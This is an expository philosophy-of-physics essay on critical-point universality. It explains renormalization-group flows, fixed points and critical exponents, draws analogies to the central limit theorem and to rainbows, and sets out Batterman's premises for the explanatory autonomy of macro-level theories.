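# Asymptotic explanation and the universality argument for the autonomy of macro-level theories

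## Critical points, shared exponents and the puzzle they pose

In statistical physics, universality means that systems with different microscopic make-ups share the same macroscopic pattern. The standard example involves critical points, the temperatures and pressures at which the difference between two phases of matter vanishes. Near their critical points, water, xenon and certain magnets all follow the same numerical law, although their atoms have little in common. Physicists explain this agreement with the renormalization group, a method Kenneth Wilson brought to the problem in 1971. The philosopher Robert Batterman draws a general conclusion from this explanation, that theories of large-scale behavior explain things independently of small-scale detail. Several other philosophers accept the physics but reject his conclusion. The dispute is mainly about thermodynamics, but it also matters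 to anyone who hopes to describe a complicated system without tracking its internal details. Artificial neural networks are a recent candidate for this kind of description.

### Water at 647 K

A phase is a form of matter with its own characteristic properties, such as ice, liquid water or steam. At ordinary pressures, liquid turns into vapor abruptly, and while water boils, a dense phase and a thin one coexist at the same temperature. Heating water in a strong, sealed vessel with both phases present makes the liquid expand and the vapor grow denser, so their densities approach each other. They meet at the critical point, which for water is at 647 K (about 374 °C) and 22 MPa, some 220 times atmospheric pressure. Beyond this point there is only one fluid phase, so liquid can become vapor without boiling. Menon and Callender's *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes* describes one way this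 can happen, in which the liquid is heated past 647 K, its pressure is lowered below 22 MPa, and it is cooled again, all without a jump in density.

To follow the approach to the critical point one needs a quantity that measures how different the two phases still are. Physicists call it the order parameter. For water it is the density of the liquid minus the density of the vapor. For a piece of iron it is the net magnetization, which vanishes when the iron reaches 1043 K. Just below the critical temperature Tc the order parameter obeys a power law:

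order parameter ∝ ((Tc − T) / Tc)^β

The number β is a critical exponent, a power that fixes how a quantity grows or vanishes as the system nears its critical point. When β is small, the difference between the phases shrinks little until the system is close to Tc, then drops steeply. If the system comes ten times closer to Tc, the order parameter falls to 32% of its previous value when β = 1/2, but only to 75% when β = 1/8.

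Other quantities diverge at the critical point instead of vanishing. The most important is the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations in one part of a system are linked to those in another. In ordinary water, a chance excess of molecules at one spot affects the density only a few molecules away. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, define the correlation length through the rate at which this influence dies off. Near Tc, the correlation between two points a distance r apart falls roughly as exp(−r/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length, so it drops to about a third over each additional distance ξ. As T approaches Tc, ξ grows as |T − Tc|^(−ν), where ν is another critical exponent, about 0.63 for water. The forces between the molecules remain short-ranged, yet the fluid fills with droplets of vapor that contain droplets of liquid, which contain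 smaller droplets of vapor, at every size from the molecular up to ξ. The larger fluctuations scatter light and turn the clear fluid milky, an effect called critical opalescence.

### Eight fluids on one curve

Carbon dioxide has its critical point at 304 K, less than half the critical temperature of water. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim removed such differences by dividing each fluid's temperature by its critical temperature and each density by its critical density. When he plotted the densities of coexisting liquid and vapor for eight fluids this way, all the points fell on a single curve. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, presents the plot as a remarkable picture of the experimental fact of universality. Guggenheim also fitted a formula to the curve, which *Gas-Liquid Phase Transition in Statistical Mechanics* reproduces. It gives the difference between the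 liquid and vapor densities, in units of the critical density, as 3.5 × (1 − T/Tc)^(1/3), where Tc is the critical temperature.

The plot is slightly awkward evidence for universality at critical points, because most of it lies far away from them. *An experimental measurement of the coexistence curve* (2012), which applies the same formula to nuclear matter, gives the range for the liquid branch of Guggenheim's fluids as 0.55 Tc up to Tc. Agreement over so wide a range supports an older idea, the principle of corresponding states, which says that similar fluids obey the same equation when each is measured in units of its own critical values. The exponent 1/3 is a convenient fit over the whole curve rather than a measurement of β, which strictly describes only the curve's behavior as the temperature approaches Tc.

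Physicists took decades to reconcile the measured exponents for fluids with the predicted ones. *Critical-point universality and fluids* (Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, *Physics Today*, 1977) showed that data for five fluids, including water, xenon and two isotopes of helium, collapsed onto one scaled curve within 5% of the critical temperature. But the collapse needed β = 0.35, and theory predicted a distinctly lower value for fluids. Either the mismatch was real or the measurements had not come close enough to the critical point. Optical experiments in a thermostat that held its temperature steady to 20 millionths of a degree helped answer the question, giving exponents near the theoretical ones. So books give 1/3, 0.35 and 0.326 for the same fluids mostly because the measurements differed in how closely they approached Tc.

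### Which systems share which exponents

The theoretical values come from models. The oldest approach, mean field theory, assumes that each particle responds to the average state of its neighbors and ignores fluctuations around that average. It gives β = 1/2 for every substance and in every number of dimensions. Mean field theory thus already implied that different substances behave alike at their critical points, but its value for β is wrong because fluctuations dominate as the correlation length grows.

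The Ising model includes the fluctuations. It is a lattice of sites, each either "up" or "down", with a lower energy when neighboring sites match. It began as a model of a magnet, but Lee and Yang showed in 1952 that it can equally model a fluid, with "up" representing a cell of space that contains a molecule and "down" an empty cell. On a flat, two-dimensional lattice β is exactly 1/8. No exact solution is known in three dimensions, so β has to be approximated. Kompaniets and Panzer (2017), in *Minimally subtracted six loop renormalization of O(n)-symmetric φ^4 theory and critical exponents*, use the renormalization group to obtain 0.3260 with an uncertainty of 0.0005. The most precise current values come from the conformal bootstrap, which determines exponents from symmetry and consistency conditions alone. Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, reports ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612,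 each with an uncertainty only in the last few digits. Since β = ν(1 + η)/2 in three dimensions, these give β ≈ 0.3264.

| System or theory | β | Share of the order parameter left after coming ten times closer to Tc |
|---|---|---|
| Mean field theory | 1/2 | 32% |
| Two-dimensional Ising model | 1/8 | 75% |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | about 0.326 | 47% |
| Superfluid helium-4 | about 0.349 | 45% |

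The arrangement of the lattice does not affect the exponents. *Ising models on the hydrogen peroxide and other lattices* (2026) reports simulations of the model on many three-dimensional lattices, all with the same exponents within the precision of the method. Agreement between models and real substances has been tested less precisely. Rychkov's rough summary of the laboratory results for fluids and magnets of this type is ν = 0.63 ± 0.01, from measurements about twenty years old. Experiment confirms that these systems agree to within a percent or two. Further decimal places come from theory, and applying them to real substances assumes that those substances belong to the universality class theory assigns them.

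For systems with short-range forces, Levelt Sengers and colleagues explain, the critical exponents depend only on the dimension of the space and the number of components of the order parameter. A set of systems that share their exponents for this reason is a universality class. (The next section defines the term exactly, using fixed points of the renormalization group.) Water's order parameter is a single number, positive or negative, and so is that of a uniaxial magnet, whose magnetization can point only in either direction along a single axis. Both belong to the three-dimensional Ising class. Many accounts, including Menon and Callender's, group water with the magnetic transition in general, which is too broad. If the magnetization can turn freely in a plane, the order parameter has two components and the magnet belongs to the XY class. If it can point in any direction in space, there are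 three components and the magnet belongs to the Heisenberg class. Real magnets also tend to have slight preferences for one direction, which can shift their behavior from one class to another as they near Tc.

Batterman's classification of superfluid helium needs a similar correction. Liquid helium-4 becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, below about 2 K, and Batterman includes this transition in a table of β values drawn from a 1971 paper by the physicist Leo Kadanoff. The table gives 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, 0.359 for superfluid helium and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model, and Batterman concludes that all of them fall in one class, within experimental error. The errors of 1971 were large enough to allow that reading, but it is mistaken. Kadanoff (2010) explains in *Theories of Matter* that the order parameter of a superfluid is a wave function. Its value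 at each point is a complex number, which amounts to two real numbers, so helium belongs with the XY magnets.

The value 0.349 comes from calculation, so it cannot prove this. Experimenters can measure only two of helium's exponents, ν and the one for the specific heat, not β. Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues, in *The critical exponents of the superfluid transition in 4He*, computed β = 0.3486 for the XY class from simulations and series expansions. The experimental evidence is a measurement of ν made aboard the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1992, where weightlessness kept the pressure in the sample even. It gave ν = 0.6709 with an uncertainty of 0.0001, as Rychkov and Su (2023) recount in *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap*. The Ising value is 0.630, so helium is plainly not in water's class. Its measured value does not quite match the XY class either, for which simulation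 gives 0.67169 and the bootstrap 0.67175. The gap is only about a fiftieth of the distance to the Ising value, but it exceeds the stated errors, and Rychkov thinks a new experiment is needed.

This doesn't weaken the case for universality, because moving helium out of water's class groups it with magnets, which it resembles no more closely. But the classes are narrower than the slogan "all critical points are alike" suggests, and some facts about a substance still determine which class it belongs to.

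### Why exact exponents need infinite systems

The power law also implies that the free energy, the function whose derivatives give the other thermodynamic properties, is not smooth at Tc. Thermodynamics treats a phase transition as a singularity in the free energy, meaning a point where the function stops being smooth and one of its derivatives jumps or becomes infinite. Magnetization is a derivative of the free energy. Because it falls to zero as (Tc − T)^0.326 and then stays at zero, its slope is infinite at Tc, which would be impossible if the free energy were smooth there.

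Statistical mechanics, which derives bulk properties from the behavior of particles, offers only smooth free energies for finite systems. It sets F = −kT ln Z, where k is Boltzmann's constant and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E/kT) over all the states the system can be in, each with its energy E. Take a finite lattice of spins. Every term in the sum is a smooth function of temperature. A finite sum of smooth functions is smooth, the sum is always positive, and the logarithm of a smooth positive function is smooth again. So F has no singularity at any temperature above absolute zero, however many spins there are. (Mathematicians use a stronger notion than smoothness here, analyticity, but the steps are the same.)

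The solution is to take the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays constant. An infinite sum of smooth terms need not be smooth. In 1944 Lars Onsager proved from the partition function alone that the two-dimensional Ising model without a magnetic field has a true phase transition in this limit. A diverging correlation length also requires the limit, because it cannot grow to infinity in a vessel a few centimeters across.

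Kadanoff observes that the distinctions between phases are blurry in any finite body, but in everyday samples the blur is usually too fine to notice. Still, Menon and Callender point out that, in statistical mechanics, a finite block of ice warming through 260 K differs only in degree from one melting at 273 K. The same quantities change in both cases, but much faster during melting. Strictly speaking, the exact critical exponents that all these substances supposedly share belong only to infinite systems, which do not exist in any laboratory.

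### Reduction and multiple realizability

Whether thermodynamics nonetheless reduces to the physics of particles depends on what reduction means. On Ernest Nagel's classic account, a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one if its laws can be deduced from the lower-level laws together with bridge laws, which connect the vocabulary of the two theories. To deduce a law about temperature from mechanics, for instance, one needs a premise linking temperature to the motion of molecules. Menon and Callender prefer a looser notion, which they take from the philosopher Andrew Melnyk and call reduction in the "core sense". It requires that the lower-level theory, together with necessary truths such as those of mathematics, can explain every lawlike claim of the higher-level one. Nagel's account is one version of this, for people who think that explaining a law means deducing it.

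Bridge laws run into trouble when many different arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and Jerry Fodor made it famous in a 1974 paper on "special sciences" such as psychology and economics. Economics has laws about monetary exchange, but people can pay with coins, strings of shell beads or a signed check, and physics has no single kind that covers all these payments. A bridge law for "monetary exchange" would have to be a long, open-ended list. Fodor concluded that the special sciences do not reduce to physics in Nagel's way, even though every payment is a physical event.

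Menon and Callender argue that temperature is itself multiply realizable, so any notion of reduction that forbids multiple realizability would rule out reducing thermodynamics even without considering phase transitions. Butterfield and Bouatta go further and hold that universality simply is multiple realizability, and that it is no obstacle to reduction in Nagel's sense.

Critical points differ from money in that the shared property is a number. Nobody expects payments in shells and payments by check to agree in some measurable quantity to within a percent or two, so there is no such agreement to explain. The critical exponents of water, carbon dioxide, xenon and a uniaxial magnet do agree this closely, although their particles differ in mass, shape and the forces between them. We could compute the exponent for each substance from its microscopic constituents and still not know why the answers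 match. If they match because most facts about the atoms make no difference, does a theory that never mentions atoms explain critical behavior on its own, or does it still depend on atomic physics to show that those facts can be left out?

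## How the renormalization group explains universality

The renormalization group explains why water and xenon share their critical exponents without a separate calculation for each. A physicist repeatedly replaces the description of a system with a coarser one and tracks how the description changes. For two fluids at their critical points, the descriptions start out different and become more alike. The name is slightly inaccurate, because every operation in a mathematical group has an inverse, whereas coarse-graining permanently discards detail. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, remark that "renormalization semigroup" would be more accurate but never caught on.

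### Blocks of spins

In the Ising model, each matching pair of neighboring spins contributes an energy −J, and each mismatched pair contributes +J. Without a magnetic field, the model's behavior depends only on the ratio K = J/kT, called the coupling. A large K means a low temperature and a strong tendency to align.

Kadanoff proposed in 1966 to study a lattice of spins in blocks. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) recounts that he and Robert Griffiths each stated the universality hypothesis explicitly five years later. Kadanoff's illustration starts with 81 spins in a nine-by-nine square. He divides the square into nine blocks of nine spins and replaces each block with one new spin that points the way most of the old ones did. The new spins are three times as far apart, so he shrinks the picture by a factor of three to restore the original spacing.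 He then finds the coupling K' that would make a lattice of ordinary spins behave as these block spins do.

The last step is the hard one, though it is easy to define. Write H for the energy divided by −kT, so that each arrangement of the old spins has a probability proportional to exp(H). Many arrangements of the old spins lead to the same arrangement of block spins. Adding up their probabilities gives a new function H' for the block spins:

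exp(H'[block spins]) = sum of exp(H[old spins]) over all compatible old arrangements

This sum leaves the partition function Z, and therefore the free energy, unchanged. It also preserves the long-distance correlations, but every distance, measured in lattice spacings, shrinks by a factor of b (here b = 3), so the correlation length drops to ξ/b.

Unfortunately, H' is usually messier than H. Even if the old spins interacted only with their nearest neighbors, the block spins will also have weak couplings to more distant neighbors and among groups of four or more. Kadanoff assumed that near the critical point a few parameters would still suffice. Wilson's step was to admit every possible coupling from the start, so that coarse-graining changes the sizes of the couplings without adding new kinds. A system then corresponds to a list of couplings **K** = (K₁, K₂, …), or a point in a space with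 infinitely many dimensions, and coarse-graining is a rule that takes each point to another:

**K**' = R(**K**)

### Flow, fixed points and what grows

Repeating the rule moves a system from point to point, a motion called a flow. A fixed point is a list of couplings **K*** that the rule leaves unchanged, so **K*** = R(**K***). At a fixed point the correlation length must equal itself divided by b, so it is either zero or infinite. It is zero at the uninteresting fixed points, where the couplings either vanish (complete disorder) or grow without limit (complete order), and infinite at a critical fixed point. Strictly, then, only an infinite system can flow to a critical fixed point, which is one source of the later dispute about finite systems.

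Near a fixed point the rule becomes simple. For small displacements it is approximately linear, so one can choose combinations of couplings, u, that coarse-graining merely multiplies:

u' = b^y u

After n steps the displacement is b^(ny) times its original size. With b = 2, ten steps multiply it by 1,024 if y = 1 and divide it by 1,024 if y = −1. Combinations with positive y are called relevant, those with negative y irrelevant, and those with y = 0 marginal. For a marginal combination, the linear approximation does not determine whether the displacement grows, shrinks or stays the same.

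The systems that flow to a given critical fixed point make up its basin of attraction. A universality class, whose exact definition the previous section postponed, is the set of systems in one such basin. A system lies in the basin only if every relevant combination is zero. The Ising fixed point has two that matter here, the deviation from the critical temperature, t, and the magnetic field, h. In a fluid, the experimenter sets the corresponding pair to zero by adjusting temperature and pressure, which is why water's critical point is a single point on a chart of temperature against pressure. Water and xenon reach their critical points at different temperatures and pressures, but once both are there, the remaining differences between them lie in irrelevant directions, and coarse-graining shrinks them.

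The exponents follow from the y values of the relevant directions. Suppose a system starts slightly off its critical temperature, at a small t. Each step multiplies t by b^(y_t) and divides the correlation length by b. Keep going until the deviation is about 1, when the system is no longer near criticality and its correlation length is about one lattice spacing. If the blocks are then L spacings wide, L^(y_t) × t ≈ 1. The original correlation length must have been about L, so

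ξ ∝ t^(−1/y_t), or ν = 1/y_t

A similar argument gives β. The free energy per spin obeys f(t, h) = L^(−d) f(L^(y_t) t, L^(y_h) h), where d is the dimension of the space, because each block of L^d old spins becomes one new spin. The magnetization is the derivative of f with respect to h. Taking that derivative at h = 0 and again choosing L so that L^(y_t) t = 1 gives

β = (d − y_h) / y_t

In two dimensions the Ising values are y_t = 1 and y_h = 15/8, so β = 1/8, which matches the exact solution. In three dimensions Rychkov's figures for ν and η correspond to y_t ≈ 1.587 and y_h ≈ 2.482, and (3 − 2.482)/1.587 gives the familiar β ≈ 0.326. These formulas contain no molecular details. The y values depend only on how the rule R acts near the fixed point, so they are the same for every system in the basin.

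### A square lattice with one coupling

For a chain of spins anyone can carry out the procedure by hand. Sum over every second spin. A spin between two matching neighbors contributes 2 cosh 2K to the sum, and a spin between two mismatched ones contributes 2. A direct coupling K' between the two neighbors has the same effect if

K' = (1/2) ln cosh 2K

The new coupling is always smaller than the old one. Starting from K = 1, for example, the next values are 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. A chain therefore flows to disorder from any temperature above absolute zero and has no critical point.

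On a square lattice the same sum fails, because each spin has four neighbors and removing it couples them all together. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff got around this with an approximation. They took the bonds off every second row and column and laid them on top of the bonds in the adjacent ones. The remaining bonds become twice as strong, or 2^(d−1) times as strong in d dimensions, as *Continued functions and critical exponents* (2023) sets out. Every spin that has to go now has just two neighbors or none, so the formula for the chain applies with 2K in place of K:

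K' = (1/2) ln cosh 4K

This rule has a fixed point at K ≈ 0.305. Two systems that start about 3% apart, on either side of it, separate slowly at first and then quickly.

| Steps | Block width (old spacings) | Coupling, starting at 0.300 | Coupling, starting at 0.310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.096 | 0.745 |

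The first system ends up disordered and the second ordered. The exponent ν comes from the slope of the rule at the fixed point, 2 tanh 4K ≈ 1.68. Setting this slope equal to 2^y gives y ≈ 0.747, so ν = 1/y ≈ 1.34.

So the approximation correctly gives a critical point on the square lattice and none on the chain, and it gets the flow on both sides of that point right. Its numerical estimates are poor compared with Onsager's solution, which gives a critical coupling of 0.441 and ν = 1 exactly. The approximation does worse in three dimensions, where it gives ν ≈ 1.06. The true value is 0.63, and mean field theory comes closer to it with 0.5.

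The errors in the critical coupling and in ν have different causes. If one sums over spins before moving bonds, the fixed point moves to 0.609, twice the earlier value, but the slope and ν stay the same. *The Merged Potts-Clock Model* (2023) describes a mixture of the two orders that physicists can adjust to give the exact Ising transition temperature. *Critical properties of Ising model on Sierpinski fractals* uses a version that increases the scale continuously instead of doubling it. In two dimensions, this version gives the exact critical coupling, 0.441, but its exponent is still 1.33. *Continued functions and critical exponents* suggests that moving the bonds may misplace the critical point but leaves ν unaffected. The claim about ν cannot be right, because the calculated value is a third too large.

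*The Merged Potts-Clock Model* points out that the Migdal-Kadanoff rule is exact for a hierarchical lattice, which is built by repeatedly replacing every bond with a small cluster of bonds. The exponent of 1.34, though wrong for the square lattice, is therefore correct for the hierarchical one.

A more basic limitation is that a rule with one coupling has no irrelevant directions. It can illustrate how an exponent comes out of a flow, but not how different materials share that exponent, because it leaves out everything that could distinguish them. Calculations that keep several couplings do better on both counts. *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) collects results for the two-dimensional Ising model from block-spin methods, several of them from the 1970s. Apart from one failure on the triangular lattice, the results correspond to ν between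 0.98 and 1.03.

### The bell curve as a fixed point

The central limit theorem provides an exactly computable example of irrelevant directions. It states that the sum of many independent random quantities, suitably rescaled, approaches a normal distribution almost regardless of how each quantity is distributed. In *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, Jona-Lasinio derives the theorem as a flow. Each step adds an independent copy to a random variable and divides the sum by √2, and the result becomes the variable for the next step. Adding the copy corresponds to forming a block, and dividing by √2 to rescaling.

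It helps to describe a distribution by its cumulants. The first is the mean and the second the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve. For independent variables the cumulants of a sum are the sums of the cumulants, and dividing a variable by √2 divides its n-th cumulant by 2^(n/2). One step therefore multiplies the n-th cumulant by

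2 × 2^(−n/2) = 2^(1 − n/2)

The mean grows by a factor of √2 at each step, so it is relevant, and one has to set it to zero at the start. The variance does not change, so it is marginal, and each variance has its own bell curve. The higher cumulants all shrink, the third by a factor of √2, the fourth by a factor of 2, and the rest faster. A bell curve's cumulants beyond the second are all zero, so it is the fixed point. Jona-Lasinio finds the same factors by the method used for spins, taking a small deformation of the bell curve and following it through one step.

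An exponential distribution, such as the waiting time for a radioactive decay, and a coin flip that pays +1 or −1 are very different starting points. The exponential is lopsided, with a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6 (the third and fourth cumulants in units set by the variance). The coin flip has only two possible values, a skewness of 0 and an excess kurtosis of −2. After ten steps, each variable combines 1,024 copies of the original. Skewness has shrunk 32-fold and excess kurtosis 1,024-fold, leaving the exponential with 0.0625 and 0.006 and the coin with 0 and −0.002. Both are now close to the same bell curve, whose shape does not depend on which distribution they started from.

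Some distributions do not flow to the bell curve. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The sum of two independent Cauchy variables is again Cauchy and twice as wide. Dividing by √2 leaves it 1.41 times as wide as before, so after ten steps it is 32 times as wide and no closer to a bell curve. If we divide by 2 instead, the Cauchy distribution is itself a fixed point. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) shows that changing the divisor in this way produces a family of fixed points, the Lévy stable laws, and studies which distributions each one attracts. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (Amir, 2019) derives these limits in a similar way, along with the three limiting distributions for the largest value in a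 long series.

The bell curve's universality class thus ends where the tails become too heavy for the variance to be finite. Membership depends on how fast the tails fall off, whatever the shape of the middle of the distribution, which is irrelevant. This boundary can be hard to see in practice. A Cauchy distribution cut off at a million times its width has finite variance, so it must eventually flow to the bell curve, but the cutoff makes little difference until about twenty steps, or a million variables.

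### When the variables depend on each other

The spins in a magnet depend on one another, and at the critical point this dependence extends across the whole system. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that near a critical point the variables therefore have to be regrouped differently, and a different limit theorem applies. The typical size of a sum of N independent variables grows as N^0.5, while the total magnetization of a block of N spins in the three-dimensional Ising model at its critical point grows as N^0.83, since y_h/d = 2.482/3. These fluctuations grow faster than N^0.5, so dividing the magnetization by N^0.5 does not produce a bell curve.

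Jona-Lasinio shows how this happens in Freeman Dyson's hierarchical model, which is simple enough to solve. Spins interact in pairs, the pairs interact with other pairs, and so on upward, with a constant c between 1 and 2 that sets how slowly the interaction weakens with distance. Jona-Lasinio starts with spins whose values follow a bell curve, so every step can be calculated exactly. When c = 1.5, the critical temperature is 6 in the model's units. At a temperature of 10, the variance of the rescaled sum approaches 2.5, and the ordinary central limit theorem still holds with a changed variance. At 6.25 the variance is 25, and at 6 it is infinite. To get a finite, nonzero variance at 6, one has to divide the sum by about 1.63 each time the number of spins doubles, instead of 1.41.

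With the new divisor, one direction that was marginal for independent variables becomes relevant. The starting variance now has to be right, which in this model means the temperature has to be right. The fourth-order deformation shrinks to 0.89 of its size at each step, so the limit is still a bell curve. When c is below √2 (about 1.41), this deformation grows instead, and the critical system flows to a different fixed point, which is not a bell curve. The Ising model in two or three dimensions also has a critical fixed point of this kind. This is why its exponents in three dimensions are not simple fractions like those of mean field theory, although in two dimensions they happen to be simple fractions.

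### What the method assumes

The hierarchical model also shows why the range of the forces matters. Its exponents change with c, so the rate at which the interaction weakens is a microscopic detail that never becomes irrelevant. The usual explanation of universality assumes short-range forces and a uniform system, so that a block interacts mainly with the blocks next to it. Real magnets do not strictly meet this assumption, because their atoms also exert weak magnetic dipole forces on each other over long distances. Butterfield and Bouatta give this as a case in which a relevant contribution moves a ferromagnet from one universality class to another. Kadanoff notes that mean field theory works well where forces have a very long range. It works for conventional superconductors until they are extremely close to the transition.

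Coarse-graining also requires a wide range of scales between the atomic spacing and the correlation length ξ. Batterman emphasizes that near a critical point no other characteristic length lies between the two, so one can enlarge the blocks many times without reaching a new one. The number of enlargements depends on how close the system is to Tc. If ξ is t^(−0.63) atomic spacings, where t is the fractional distance from Tc, a fluid 1% away has a correlation length of about 18 spacings, which allows about four doublings of the block size. At 0.01%, the correlation length is about 330 spacings, which allows about eight.

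The influence of an irrelevant coupling disappears only in the limit, so some of it remains at any finite distance from the critical point. In the three-dimensional Ising class, the slowest irrelevant coupling has y ≈ −0.83, so it shrinks to about 9% of its initial size over 18 lattice spacings and to below 1% over 330. Exponents extracted from data several percent away from Tc can therefore be off, and the measured β of fluids drifts from 0.35 toward 0.326, as we should expect.

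Critical behavior also requires tuning. Almost every system flows to one of the two trivial fixed points, and only a system with exactly the right temperature and field stays in the critical basin. The analogy with the central limit theorem is weaker here. Subtracting the mean is enough to reach the bell curve, but a fluid must be at a particular temperature and pressure, both of which depend on its molecules.

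Finally, the renormalization group requires a choice of how to coarse-grain. Batterman says that the choice of averaging scheme almost doesn't matter, though he concedes that matching the new couplings to the old is partly an art. Jona-Lasinio shows that if a smooth change of variables turns one transformation into another, both have the same exponents. This result doesn't guarantee that approximate calculations will agree. Efrati and colleagues found that one popular approximation produced two neighboring fixed points where the theory requires only one. It also gave badly wrong exponents on a triangular lattice, and they say they don't know why it fails there or works so well on other lattices. Allowing more complicated block variables did not improve its results. Newer methods that write the system as a network of tensors (multi-index arrays of numbers) provide a natural measure of the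 error in each step, and *Three-dimensional real space renormalization group with well-controlled approximations* (2024) applies them in three dimensions.

### Why dimension and symmetry remain

Given these assumptions, the method explains why so few facts about a material affect its exponents. Batterman recounts Kadanoff's test case, in which one starts with a magnet where only nearest neighbors interact and gradually switches on an interaction between next-nearest neighbors. This shifts the critical temperature and the scales on which one measures field, temperature and magnetization. The functions that relate these quantities keep the same form, and the exponents don't change. Once the temperature has been readjusted, the new interaction moves the flow's starting point to another place in the same basin.

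A change of dimension is different, because no small adjustment of the couplings turns a film into a bulk solid. The dimension sets how many spins go into each block, b^d, and in the Migdal-Kadanoff rule it sets how much the bonds strengthen. That factor is the only difference there between the square lattice, which has a critical point, and the chain, which has none. Dimension also determines whether mean field exponents are correct. Above four dimensions they are, because the coupling between fluctuations is irrelevant. Below four that coupling is relevant, and the flow leads to a different fixed point. Wilson and Michael Fisher used this to calculate exponents for a dimension slightly below four, where the new fixed point lies close to the old one.

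Symmetry survives for a related reason. If flipping every spin leaves the energy of a magnet unchanged, then flipping every block spin leaves the coarse-grained energy unchanged, so the flow never generates a term that favors "up". A small violation of the symmetry grows, because a term that favors "up" is a magnetic field, which is relevant. The number of spin components works similarly. A slight preference for one axis can shift a real magnet between classes because it grows under coarse-graining, which carries the magnet away from the Heisenberg fixed point to the Ising one.

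Fluids complicate this, because a real liquid and its vapor are not symmetric in the way that "up" and "down" are. Only the idealized lattice version of a fluid has that symmetry exactly. For water, the experimenter removes the relevant part of the asymmetry by adjusting temperature and pressure, and the rest is irrelevant. So the symmetry that determines water's exponents belongs to the fixed point, and water molecules need not have it.

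Nobody has followed the flow from the forces between water molecules to the fixed point. To calculate exponents, physicists often begin with a simplified energy function for the order parameter that already has the right dimension and symmetry, and leave its connection to the atoms to separate studies. Alexander Franklin favors this version of the method as the explanation of universality, while Batterman favors Kadanoff's blocks. Either way, the claim that water belongs to the Ising class rests on laboratory measurements and general reasoning about which couplings are irrelevant.

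## Asymptotic explanation and the argument for autonomy, premise by premise

The renormalization group answers a type of question that, in Batterman's view, most philosophical accounts of explanation cannot handle. He usually introduces this type of question with rainbows. Explaining why a particular rainbow has the bands it has may require mentioning the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. But one can also ask why rainbows in general look alike, although no two showers contain the same drops. Batterman doubts that even an explanation of every individual rainbow would explain why they look alike.

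Batterman (2004), in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil?"*, distinguishes two types of why-question. A type (i) question asks why a given instance of a pattern occurred, such as why this water's exponent is 0.326. A type (ii) question asks why we can expect patterns of that type to occur at all, such as why water and xenon share an exponent. He calls an answer to a type (ii) question an asymptotic explanation if it takes a limit and shows which details drop out along the way.

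### What raindrops share

The light that makes the main bow enters a drop, reflects once off the back and leaves. If a ray strikes a spherical drop at an angle i to the perpendicular and bends to an angle r inside, it turns through a total angle of

D = 180° + 2i − 4r, where sin i = n sin r

Here n is the refractive index, about 1.333 for water. The drop's radius does not appear. As the entry point moves from the center of the drop toward the edge, D falls to a minimum of 138° and rises again. Near the minimum, a change in entry point hardly changes D. Rays that strike between 80% and 92% of the way to the edge all leave within 1.4° of the minimum, while rays from an equally wide band at the center spread over 7°. The light is therefore concentrated near 138°, and an observer sees a bright arc 42° from the point opposite the sun.

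A caustic is a curve or surface along which neighboring rays crowd together. The bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool are caustics too, and *Common principles behind rainbows and boat wakes* (2025) extends the same mathematics to the waves behind a boat. Caustics are common because small changes don't remove them. Any smooth function looks like a parabola near a typical minimum, so squashing the drop slightly moves the minimum and changes the parabola's steepness but doesn't remove the minimum. Batterman calls this property structural stability.

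Ray theory wrongly predicts infinitely bright light at a caustic, and it misses the faint extra bands that some rainbows show inside the main arc. In 1803 Thomas Young explained those bands by the interference of light waves. George Airy worked out the full wave theory near the caustic more than thirty years later, as Physics World's *Deconstructing rainbows* recounts. In Airy's theory every caustic of this simple kind produces the same curve of brightness against angle, the square of what is now called the Airy function, and the drop affects only the curve's position and scale.

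Drop size affects the rainbow people see. The gap between the main band and the first extra one is proportional to (λ/a)^(2/3), where λ is the wavelength of the light and a is the radius of the drop. For green light, the gap is about 0.7° with drops of radius 0.5 mm and 2.0° with drops of radius 0.1 mm. Batterman therefore overstates the case when he writes that the spacings and intensities of different rainbows are the same. Rainbows share a curve once each is measured in its own units, and critical fluids agree in the same sense, since each has its own scales of temperature and field.

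### Five premises

Batterman never numbers the steps by which he gets from such cases to the autonomy of large-scale theories. Drawn together from his writings, they come to this:

1. Universality is multiple realizability: different small-scale arrangements produce one large-scale pattern.
2. Separate derivations of the pattern, one for each system, do not explain why the systems agree.
3. A demonstration that the differences between the systems do not affect the pattern does explain it.
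4. The renormalization group gives this demonstration by way of fixed points that only infinite systems reach.
5. A theory of finitely many constituents cannot supply such an explanation.

The conclusion is that explanation at the macro level is independent of microscopic detail.

**Universality and multiple realizability.** Batterman identified universality with multiple realizability in "Multiple Realizability and Universality" (2000), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* cites for the claim that multiple realizability occurs in physics. This premise extends the argument beyond critical points. If the similar behavior of water and xenon near their critical points is the same phenomenon as the similarity of human and octopus pain, an explanation of the first may suggest how to explain the second.

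Batterman's 2021 book, *A Middle Way*, uses the comparison against a familiar reductionist reply to multiple realizability, which is to reduce locally by identifying pain with one process in humans and another in octopuses. Batterman answers that this may account for pain in each animal but doesn't explain how such different creatures come to have pain in common. Franklin and Robertson's 2022 review of the book, also titled *A Middle Way*, assesses the approaches to reduction that he attacks.

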